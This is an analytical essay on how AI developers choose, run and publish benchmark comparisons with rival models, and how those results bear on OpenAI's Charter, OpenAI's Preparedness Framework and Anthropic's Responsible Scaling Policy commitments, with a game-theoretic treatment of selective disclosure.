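# Why AI developers may withhold or shape capability evaluations of rival systems

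## What is a rival evaluation, and where do the numbers come from?

Companies that build large AI models test them and publish some of the scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually publish a new model's scores beside those of competitors' models, in a table that many readers take as a ranking. The developer chooses which tests to run on a competitor's model, how much effort to put into getting good results from it, and which results to publish, all while competing with that model's maker for customers. This raises the questions of whether developers withhold or shape such results, what they would gain, and how outsiders could tell.

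### The basic terms

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a web browser. Whether the model refuses when a stranger asks it to do so is a question of safe behaviour, which needs a different test. Most capability evaluations use a benchmark, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) defines as a dataset of inputs and desired outputs for some task, plus a method of scoring. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked whether each of a set of film reviews is positive or negative, and its score is the share it gets right.

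For harder tasks, a model needs a harness, the software that sets its tools, memory, number of attempts and time during a test. The choice of harness can change a score substantially. The results table for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists two scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. The model scored 64.7% in a harness named Terminus-2 and 77.3% in OpenAI's own.

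Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance, such as by building a better harness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports results on a task in which a model must make a piece of code run faster. The older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup in the standard harness and a 427-fold speedup in an experimental one. The newer Mythos Preview reached 399-fold in the standard harness, so the older model scored higher than the newer one when testers put more effort into elicitation.

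A self-report is a score that a developer publishes for its own model. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a score of 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer. Self-reports appear in launch posts and in system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its capabilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has sections on safeguards and on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities.

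A rival evaluation is a capability evaluation that one developer runs or reports on another developer's model. Running a test takes much more work than reporting someone else's number, and launch tables mix the two kinds of results.

### Three sources for a rival's figure

A developer can get a rival's score by copying it from the rival's own report, running the test on the rival's model, or taking the score from an outside evaluator. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) includes scores obtained in all three ways. Google used competitors' self-reported numbers by default. For Claude 4.5 Haiku and Grok 4.1 Fast, it took the scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, and it ran CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, itself.

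Developers often copy the figures a rival has published, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* does so by default. A copied figure is the rival's claim about its own model, under conditions the rival chose, so nobody can accuse the publishing developer of running the test badly. But developers can copy only what the rival chose to publish, and a copied figure doesn't show how the two models compare under the same conditions. It may also be wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation, checks self-reported GPQA Diamond scores against its own runs, which it treats as the stronger estimate.

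A developer can avoid this problem by running the rival model itself. When reporting results for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind tested OpenAI's o3 on a coding benchmark because the official leaderboard had no score for o3. A rerun can also put both models under the same conditions. But the developer then controls the elicitation of a competitor's model and has little commercial reason to do it well. When Google DeepMind ran Claude 4.5 Haiku on a quiz of factual questions, the model kept declining to answer, saying that it had no reliable information. Google, to its credit, disclosed this, but a reader still can't tell from the score whether the model didn't know the answers or would have given them under a different prompt. Academic research offers some evidence that people understate the performance of methods they want to beat. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76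 papers claiming that machine learning solved certain equations faster than older numerical methods, 60 of which underreported how well the older methods did. That rate may not apply to AI companies.

An outside evaluator has no model of its own to sell. Artificial Analysis, for example, tests every model under common settings, which its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out. On 17 November 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked that model second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Such a ranking compares models under one stated protocol, but it doesn't show the best that each could do, since common settings may suit some models better than others. Outside scores are also often missing when a developer needs them. Dartmouth's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison*, a guide for the college's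 own users, warns that independent groups cannot keep up with new models.

### What developers use the figures for

Marketing is the most visible use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which is a claim about every competitor. OpenAI was more specific about the successor. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI put the new Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine that involved a fallback model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called OpenAI's launch graphs "somewhat selected" and noted that some showed only OpenAI models.

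Developers also need to know how their models compare with rivals' to plan research. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A company in that position wants accurate numbers on its competitor, including those that show the competitor ahead, but planning gives it no reason to publish them.

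Rivals' scores can also help a developer judge the risk from its own models. Anthropic wanted to know whether its models were improving faster than before, because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Its staff pooled benchmark results for about 300 models, including other developers' models, with most of the data coming from Epoch AI's public dataset. They used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and test-takers' ability together. Rivals' scores helped set the scale on which Anthropic measured the trend in its own models. Those models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the break between the two periods. Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI doing the research.

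Finally, a rival's score can determine whether a commitment applies. OpenAI's 2018 Charter has a stop-and-assist clause, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to artificial general intelligence first. A finding that obliges or permits a developer to change its conduct under such a commitment is a trigger. Under this clause, the trigger would be a finding about another developer's model.

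### A worked example: the Mythos Preview table

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April 2026. The company kept the model from general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, so most outsiders had to rely on the card. The trade magazine R&D World compiled the card's results into a table of 19 rows, with columns for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ten of the 19 cells for GPT-5.4 are empty.

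In the card itself, Anthropic's summary table has 14 rows, with six cells empty for GPT-5.4 and six for Gemini 3.1 Pro. R&D World added five rows from other parts of the card, four of which had no GPT-5.4 figure. The ten empty GPT-5.4 cells compare with OpenAI's launch post as follows.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | In the card's summary table? | GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's launch post |
|---|---|---|---|
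| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | yes | none |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | yes | none |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 59.0% | yes | none |
| MMMLU | 92.7% | yes | none |
| CharXiv Reasoning, no tools | 86.1% | yes | none |
| CharXiv Reasoning, with tools | 93.2% | yes | none |
| LAB-Bench FigQA, with tools | 89.0% | no | none |
| BrowseComp | 86.9% | no | 82.7% (GPT-5.4 Pro: 89.3%) |
| CyberGym | 0.83 | no | none |
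| Cybench | 100% | no | none |

R&D World explained the empty cells in its table as "not released". That is wrong for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, because OpenAI had published a score for GPT-5.4 and a higher one for the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro.

The gaps also affected the headline. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview led "17 of 18 published comparisons". Going by the magazine's longer table, only 11 rows contain a figure for any OpenAI or Google model. In the other seven, the "competitor" is Anthropic's own Opus 4.6. One of those seven is BrowseComp, where GPT-5.4 Pro's published score is slightly higher than Mythos Preview's, although the two companies used different search tools.

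Anthropic mostly copied the GPT-5.4 figures that appear in its summary table. Seven of the eight match OpenAI's launch post to the decimal. The eighth, for a mathematics olympiad, presumably comes from a leaderboard, which the table's caption allows for. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports its own test of GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench with longer time limits, where it measured 75.3%, against 92.1% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview leads by 6.9 points in the summary table, which uses OpenAI's self-reported score, and by 16.8 points in the rerun, so the size of a lead can depend as much on the source of the figures and the test conditions as on the models.

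So why would a cell be empty? Several of the explanations are innocent:

- There was nothing to copy. This fits nine of the ten cells, at least as far as the launch post goes. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, OpenAI had publicly explained why it no longer ran the test, and a June table from R&D World (2026) has no score for the later GPT-5.5 either.
- A rerun costs money and staff time, and sometimes it needs special software. Anthropic used an internal harness for SWE-bench Multimodal.
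- The tester doesn't trust the result. Anthropic left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the longer Terminal-Bench test because it could no longer reproduce the model's earlier scores, including those from its own tests.
- The test was there to compare Anthropic's models with each other. The BrowseComp discussion, for example, is about progress since Opus 4.6.

Others are interested:

- The rival's published score would spoil the row.
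- The developer ran the test, disliked the answer and kept it.
- The developer expected a close result and chose not to look. This leaves no awkward number in anybody's files, and from outside it is identical to saving money.

An innocent explanation seems better for most of the gaps in the GPT-5.4 column, because a developer that mostly copies its rival's published scores will have gaps wherever the rival published none. That doesn't explain the missing BrowseComp score, but self-interest is a shaky explanation too. The score for plain GPT-5.4, the model in Anthropic's column, would have made Mythos Preview look good. Anthropic also left the benchmark out of its summary table and described it as close to saturation.

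The blanks for CharXiv are harder to judge. Anthropic tested GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a subset of the questions to check whether models had memorised the answers, so a lack of access doesn't explain the blanks. They are still defensible, because a score on a subset doesn't belong in a row of full results.

### The four cases

Any capability result a developer holds is about its own model or a rival's, and the developer has either published it or not. The Mythos Preview card contains some evidence of all four combinations.

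| | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Own model | Mythos Preview's 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified | Any Mythos Preview score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images |
| Rival's model | Anthropic's rerun of GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench | Anthropic's attempts to reproduce Gemini 3.1 Pro's Terminal-Bench scores |

Outsiders can see the published column. They can also check its figures if they can get access to the model, but few could get access to Mythos Preview.

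Readers know about the two examples in the unpublished column only because Anthropic chose to mention them. It wrote that it was omitting MMMU-Pro because many of the test's images had turned up in the training data, and it explained the Gemini problem in a footnote. Without the footnote, a reader would have seen one more missing Gemini score. Anyone with access to a rival's released model can run the missing test, but their result won't show whether the developer had already run it or what the developer found. Outsiders can learn that only from a disclosure, a leak or an insider.

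## What do charters and safety policies say about a rival that pulls ahead?

Some developers have promised to change what they do if a competitor gets ahead, or if no competitor is close. For these developers, an evaluation of a rival's system can affect whether those promises apply, as well as how their own models rank at launch. OpenAI's Charter promises to help a rival that gets close to AGI first, and its safety policy lets it adjust its safeguards after a rival's risky release. Anthropic promises to slow down if it has a large lead, so its promise may not apply if a competitor is strong.

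### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI says in its Charter that it fears a race in the last stage of AGI development, with no time for safety precautions. If the trailing company joins the leader, the leader no longer has to hurry to beat it. The clause about joining a rival also fits OpenAI's stated mission, which the company would consider fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which concerns OpenAI's legal duties, similarly quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

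The promise applies if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI would need different evidence for each part of that condition.

A capability evaluation can't show that a project is value-aligned or safety-conscious. OpenAI would have to look at what the rival plans to do with AGI, who controls the rival, and how it has handled dangerous models. The Charter doesn't define either term or specify who applies them, so the decision presumably rests with OpenAI, which has wide discretion. OpenAI could refuse to assist a rival that led on every benchmark if it thought the rival was reckless or likely to keep the benefits of AGI for itself. The clause also refers to a single project, so OpenAI would have to choose if two rivals qualified.

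Judging whether a rival is "close to building AGI" requires a forecast. OpenAI's example of when the clause would apply is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". No benchmark gives that probability, so a forecaster would have to estimate it from the rival's current models, how fast they are improving, how much computing power the rival will have, and what its models still can't do. The rival keeps much of this evidence private, including the models it hasn't released.

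Scores can still push such a forecast past 50%. Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has a 40% chance of building AGI within two years, or odds of 2 to 3. It then tests the rival's system and gets a result that is twice as likely if the rival will succeed in that time as if it won't. That doubles the odds to 4 to 3, a chance of about 57%, and the condition now holds. If OpenAI had started at 10%, the same result would have raised its estimate only to about 18%. So one evaluation of a rival could determine whether the condition holds if OpenAI's estimate was already near 50%. But OpenAI doesn't specify in the Charter whose forecast counts, and two sensible forecasters could easily start on opposite sides of 50%.

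The phrase "before we do" also requires OpenAI to forecast its own progress. If OpenAI believes it is just as close to AGI as a rival, the rival hasn't come close first and the promise doesn't apply. OpenAI is badly placed to make this comparison, even if it tries to be fair. Its staff can test its own unreleased models with the best harness they have, but they can usually test only a rival's released models, and probably with less elicitation. That would tend to make OpenAI's position look better than it is. If OpenAI comes close to AGI and a rival then overtakes it, the promise, read literally, doesn't apply because OpenAI came close first, although the danger of a race is the same.

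All of this depends on the Charter's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply it, a tester has to decide which humans to compare with and how to count "most". If AI systems beat professionals at every task done on a computer but can't lay bricks or nurse patients, whether they meet that standard may depend on whether the tester counts jobs, hours or wages, and OpenAI doesn't specify which. The systems must also be highly autonomous, and a model that does each task well when a person assigns and checks it may not be able to do a whole job alone. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from paid occupations, comes closer to the definition than a science quiz does, but it covers only part of it. The definition is loose enough that some people can argue the triggering condition already holds while others think AGI is decades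 away.

Even if everyone agreed that the condition held, it isn't clear what OpenAI would have to do. It promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" the project and leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. That could mean sharing some safety research, or giving up its own training runs and lending the rival its computers. The rival would have to accept the terms, and an agreement between two leading companies not to compete could violate antitrust law. OpenAI also argues in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society, and it would struggle to stay there if it stopped competing.

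### Is the clause still in force?

The full clause was still on OpenAI's Charter page in August 2026. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, and the agreements behind that change reportedly preserved the Charter.

But OpenAI's newer statement of its principles, published on 26 April 2026, doesn't include the stop-and-assist clause. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The closest match to the clause is under resilience, where OpenAI says it expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is an expectation, not a commitment like the Charter's. It doesn't depend on a rival being ahead, and OpenAI could collaborate in this way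 while competing as hard as ever.

Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". That may be right, but it goes further than Altman's text, which doesn't mention the Charter or withdraw anything in it. The two documents also have much the same stated role. OpenAI describes the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission, and Altman introduces his five as "the principles that guide our work". He also promises that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. If he meant to drop the clause, that was such a change, and he gave no reason for it in the document.

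Altman's other writing suggests a possible reason. In a post on his personal blog, quoted by Euronews, he compares AGI to a "ring of power" and argues that nobody should have the ring. In the principles he likewise prefers that many people hold power over AI, and warns against leaving it with a handful of companies. Someone who believes this could reasonably object to stop-and-assist, because putting two leading developers' efforts behind one project concentrates power further. The Charter's counterargument is that a race may be the greater danger, and that the clause covers only projects OpenAI considers value-aligned. Altman doesn't discuss this trade-off in the principles.

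The clause may not be enforceable. The main legal argument in Not For Private Gain's letter rests on OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation, the nonprofit's founding document. The letter cites the Charter as evidence of what the Articles mean, in case their text is ambiguous. A court could give the Charter some weight as evidence without ordering OpenAI to assist a competitor.

The clause is a published promise that OpenAI had not formally withdrawn by August 2026, but its chief executive left it out when he restated the company's principles. It would be unwise to count on the clause. Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence whether the 2026 principles replace the Charter where the two differ, or whether OpenAI has ever assessed a rival against the clause. OpenAI's leaders have since suggested a different way to slow a race. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*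 (2026), Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on 30 November 2026 on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models. It sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that a model needs at each level. OpenAI revised it in April 2025, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported at the time that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revision also included a provision about rivals. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would:

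- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed
- publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's

To use the provision, OpenAI would need a capability evaluation showing that the rival's system is dangerous and a test showing that the rival's safeguards are weaker. The phrase "rigorously confirm" suggests that a figure from the rival's launch post wouldn't be enough. But OpenAI promises only to acknowledge the adjustment. It could do that without publishing the rival's scores, which would make it hard for outsiders to check whether the system was as dangerous as OpenAI thought.

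The argument for the provision is that a safeguard protects people less once the same dangerous help is available from another company's model. That seems true, but a second weakly guarded model can still add to the danger, since the first may be expensive, hard to use or soon withdrawn. If several developers adopt the same provision, they can also use each adjustment to justify the next. OpenAI's last two conditions address the concern about added danger, although OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

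The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment", in part because of how it treats the level of assurance OpenAI needs. The post also said that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to "Critical" capabilities, the highest level. If so, the rival provision had little to relax at that level.

OpenAI has since published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the new document, it says it will continue to "use and evolve" the older framework.

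### Anthropic's lead over its competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Until February 2026, its main promise concerned Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's later rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones.

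In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the policy and added an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others go ahead, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, gives another reason for the change in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy should weaken that incentive, but it makes it burdensome for Anthropic to find that it is well ahead.

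Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains three commitments related to competitors. The one on Anthropic's lead applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The delay can also end when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

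Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. This can happen in two ways. First, Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Second, AI progress could accelerate to double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, or a 9-fold gain combined. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about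 81-fold.

This definition is much harder to apply to a competitor than to Anthropic. Public benchmark scores can show that a rival's models are improving faster, but not whether automated research is the cause or how many of the rival's researchers its models could replace. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little to tell whether one of its commitments applies, and will then have to rely on its own judgement.

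Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close. A high score for a rival would remove that evidence, and if Anthropic never tests its competitors' models, it may never have clear evidence that they are far behind. Ending a delay takes less evidence, because Anthropic only has to stop believing that its lead is "significant", which it doesn't define in the policy.

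Anthropic has a different commitment for when competitors are close. It applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay its own work until it can. Suppose Google and OpenAI were both close to a highly capable model and had excellent safeguards. Anthropic would have to match them. If a third company with poor safeguards then caught up, neither commitment to delay would apply. The remaining commitment depends on a rival's safety measures, not its capabilities. If a competitor has a significantly better measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay.

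The appendix names no separate judge. Under the policy's general procedures, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, approve Anthropic's published Risk Reports and any plans that follow from them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also explicitly approve a report if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in it. This is an argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks other companies' systems already pose.

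In some of these cases, Anthropic's report must also cover what the company knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors. This applies when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis. This obligation to disclose something about rival evaluations is unusual, although Anthropic may redact the public version. An outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic's leadership or the Trust decides the redactions are significant.

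### What changed in autumn 2026

The lead commitment became much less hypothetical on 10 November 2026. In a filing that day for its stock market listing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had said that it didn't consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

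As Zinner notes, the two statements can both be true. The lead commitment covers a highly capable model that Anthropic already has or "will imminently develop", so its first condition is met if the future models in the filing are imminent. Whether Anthropic then has to delay depends on how close it thinks its competitors are. The filing includes a promise of further reports on the implications of meeting the threshold.

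Even Anthropic's own progress was hard to judge. The evaluation nonprofit METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner adds that by METR's calculation the private figures implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, just short of a doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Anthropic presumably has nothing like this access to OpenAI or Google, so it would have difficulty getting clear evidence of how close they are to the threshold.

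On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause may not have been an application of the lead commitment, since Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, even if the RSP didn't require it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the delay was needed for staffing and technical changes. According to UA.News, he also warned that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January. That condition concerns Anthropic's own preparations, whereas under the appendix a delay could end because a competitor had caught up.

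The policy's wording was still unsettled in November. Zinner linked version 3.4 as current on 12 November. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported, citing TechCrunch, that Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish had also promised a report on how Anthropic measured up to the policy.

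### The Microsoft contract

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, an early investor, also used to contain an AGI clause, but it depended on OpenAI's own capability. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology didn't cover AGI, and OpenAI's board originally decided when the company had reached it. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. They removed the clause in April 2026.

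A rival model's score could not have triggered it. The history is still a useful comparison because Microsoft had money at stake and the companies ended up with an outside panel to judge. No competitor has a similar stake in the Charter's clause, or the bargaining power to demand such a panel.

The table compares the commitments. In the last column, "binds" means a rival's high score makes an obligation on the developer more likely to apply, and "frees" means the score makes an obligation less likely to apply or gives the developer more leeway.

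| Commitment | Trigger | Judge | Consequence | Effect of a high rival score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, stop-and-assist clause (status unsettled) | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does | Presumably OpenAI | OpenAI stops competing with the project and starts assisting it | Binds, if OpenAI also approves of the rival's values and safety |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, rival provision (April 2025) | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, subject to four conditions | Frees |
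| Anthropic's RSP, lead over competitors | Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Anthropic | Anthropic delays until it can argue strongly that risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Frees |
| Anthropic's RSP, competitors with strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor at or near a highly capable model can argue strongly that risk is contained | Anthropic | Anthropic matches or exceeds their efforts to reduce risk, and delays until it can | Binds if the rival's safety is strong, frees if it is weak |
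| Anthropic's RSP, better safety measures elsewhere | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better measure at similar or lower cost | Anthropic | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | None |
| OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause (removed April 2026) | OpenAI reaches AGI | OpenAI's board, with an expert panel from October 2025 | Limits on Microsoft's rights | None |

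## When does a developer gain by withholding a rival's score?

A developer that tests a rival's model and finds it ahead has an obvious reason to keep the result from its customers. If it has made a promise like OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, it may have a second reason, since critics could use the result to argue that the promise now applies. For decades, economists have studied when firms volunteer bad news, and they start from an argument that hiding it shouldn't work.

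### Why hiding a bad result shouldn't work

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument separately in 1981. Suppose everyone knows that a developer has tested its model against a rival's. Readers think the model's margin over the rival is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100 points. The developer wants them to believe the margin is large. It can withhold the result but can't lie about it.

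Suppose that only developers with margins above 90 publish. Readers would know that a silent developer's margin lies between 0 and 90, and would guess 45. Every silent developer with a margin above 45 would then do better by publishing. Once they publish, readers guess 22.5 for anyone still silent, so everyone above 22.5 publishes too. This continues until only a developer with a margin of zero has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* applies the same argument to students deciding whether to reveal their grades, and proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

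Unravelling only happens if readers know that the developer has a result, publishing has no downside for the developer, and readers think worse of a developer that stays silent. If these conditions held for AI developers, a reader could treat every empty cell in a launch table as the worst possible result. But R&D World didn't think worse of Anthropic for the blanks in the Mythos Preview results.

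A developer may also gain by withholding a rival's score when it is unsure what its readers want. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) suggests that a firm in this position may do best to say nothing. For example, a large lead at breaking into computer systems might attract security firms as customers but also alarm a regulator. A developer that can't predict which reaction will matter more may prefer to publish nothing.

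### When readers can't tell whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. He explained that investors don't know whether a manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

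The same can happen with a rival's score. Suppose the margins still range from 0 to 100, but there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, and a developer that didn't run it can't prove that. The developer publishes any margin above some threshold x and withholds any margin below it.

Readers who see no result have to average over two possibilities. If the developer didn't run the test, which has a probability of 0.5, their best guess of the margin is still 50. If it ran the test and got a result below x, which has a probability of 0.5 × x/100, the margin is x/2 on average. Their estimate is therefore

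(0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (x/100) × (x/2)) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × x/100).

A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this estimate must equal x. Multiplying out and simplifying gives

x² + 200x − 10,000 = 0,

and the positive solution is x = √20,000 − 100, or about 41.4. A developer with a margin of 60 publishes it. One with a margin of 30 stays silent, and readers credit it with 41.4.

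Out of 100 developers in this position, about 50 never ran the test, 29 ran it and published the result, and 21 ran it and withheld the result. Only about three in ten of the 71 who published nothing are therefore hiding a score, so a reader who assumed that every missing score meant the developer had lost would usually be wrong.

These numbers depend heavily on how likely readers think it is that the developer ran the test. The same calculation gives:

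| Chance that the developer ran the test | It withholds margins below | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.7 | 5% |
| 50% | 41.4 | 29% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 68% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, developers withhold a smaller share of their results, but a missing score is more likely to be one they withheld. Large developers almost certainly run some tests on their main competitors' models, but readers don't know which ones, so the chance that a developer has run any one benchmark might be anywhere in this table.

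The example unrealistically assumes that the developer never loses to its rival. If the margin instead runs from −50 to 50, so that readers expect the two models to be level on average, the calculation shifts down by 50 points and the threshold becomes about −8.6. The developer now publishes narrow defeats and hides heavy ones, because if it published nothing, readers would suspect a worse result than a narrow defeat. So a developer that publishes some results in which a rival wins may still be withholding others.

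Dye assumes that having the information is a matter of luck. This assumption favors AI developers, who in fact decide whether to run a test. If they skip the tests they expect to lose, the developers without a result are worse than average, and readers should guess a score below 50 for them. But readers who don't think about the missing result will still guess 50, so a developer can safely withhold any score below that.

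*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, would make a developer's silence easier to interpret. It asks developers for a timeline from running a test to releasing the results, and for an account of any evaluations they haven't reported. It also mentions cryptographic commitments. For example, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its test plan in advance and reveal the plan later, so that readers could check whether any planned result was missing. If developers filled in the card honestly, readers would know which tests had been run, and Dye's reason for withholding would mostly disappear. The card would do less about tests that a developer chose not to run because it feared the result.

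### News about a rival

Most of this theory concerns a firm's information about itself. *Knowing versus Telling Private Information About a Rival* (Bagnoli and Watts, 2010) instead models two competing firms, each of which knows something about the other's customers or production costs that the other doesn't. A firm that must choose its disclosure policy before it learns the information will choose to disclose. A firm can use facts about its own costs to set its prices without revealing those facts, but in the main version of the model, it can benefit from facts about a rival's costs only by revealing them and changing what the rival does.

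That result may not carry over to AI. The firms in the model disclose to influence each other, whereas a launch table is mostly for customers. A developer can also keep a rival's score secret and use it to plan its own research. Bagnoli and Watts considered a somewhat similar case, in which information about the rival's customers also bears directly on the informed firm's own sales. In that case, firms that compete on price choose not to disclose.

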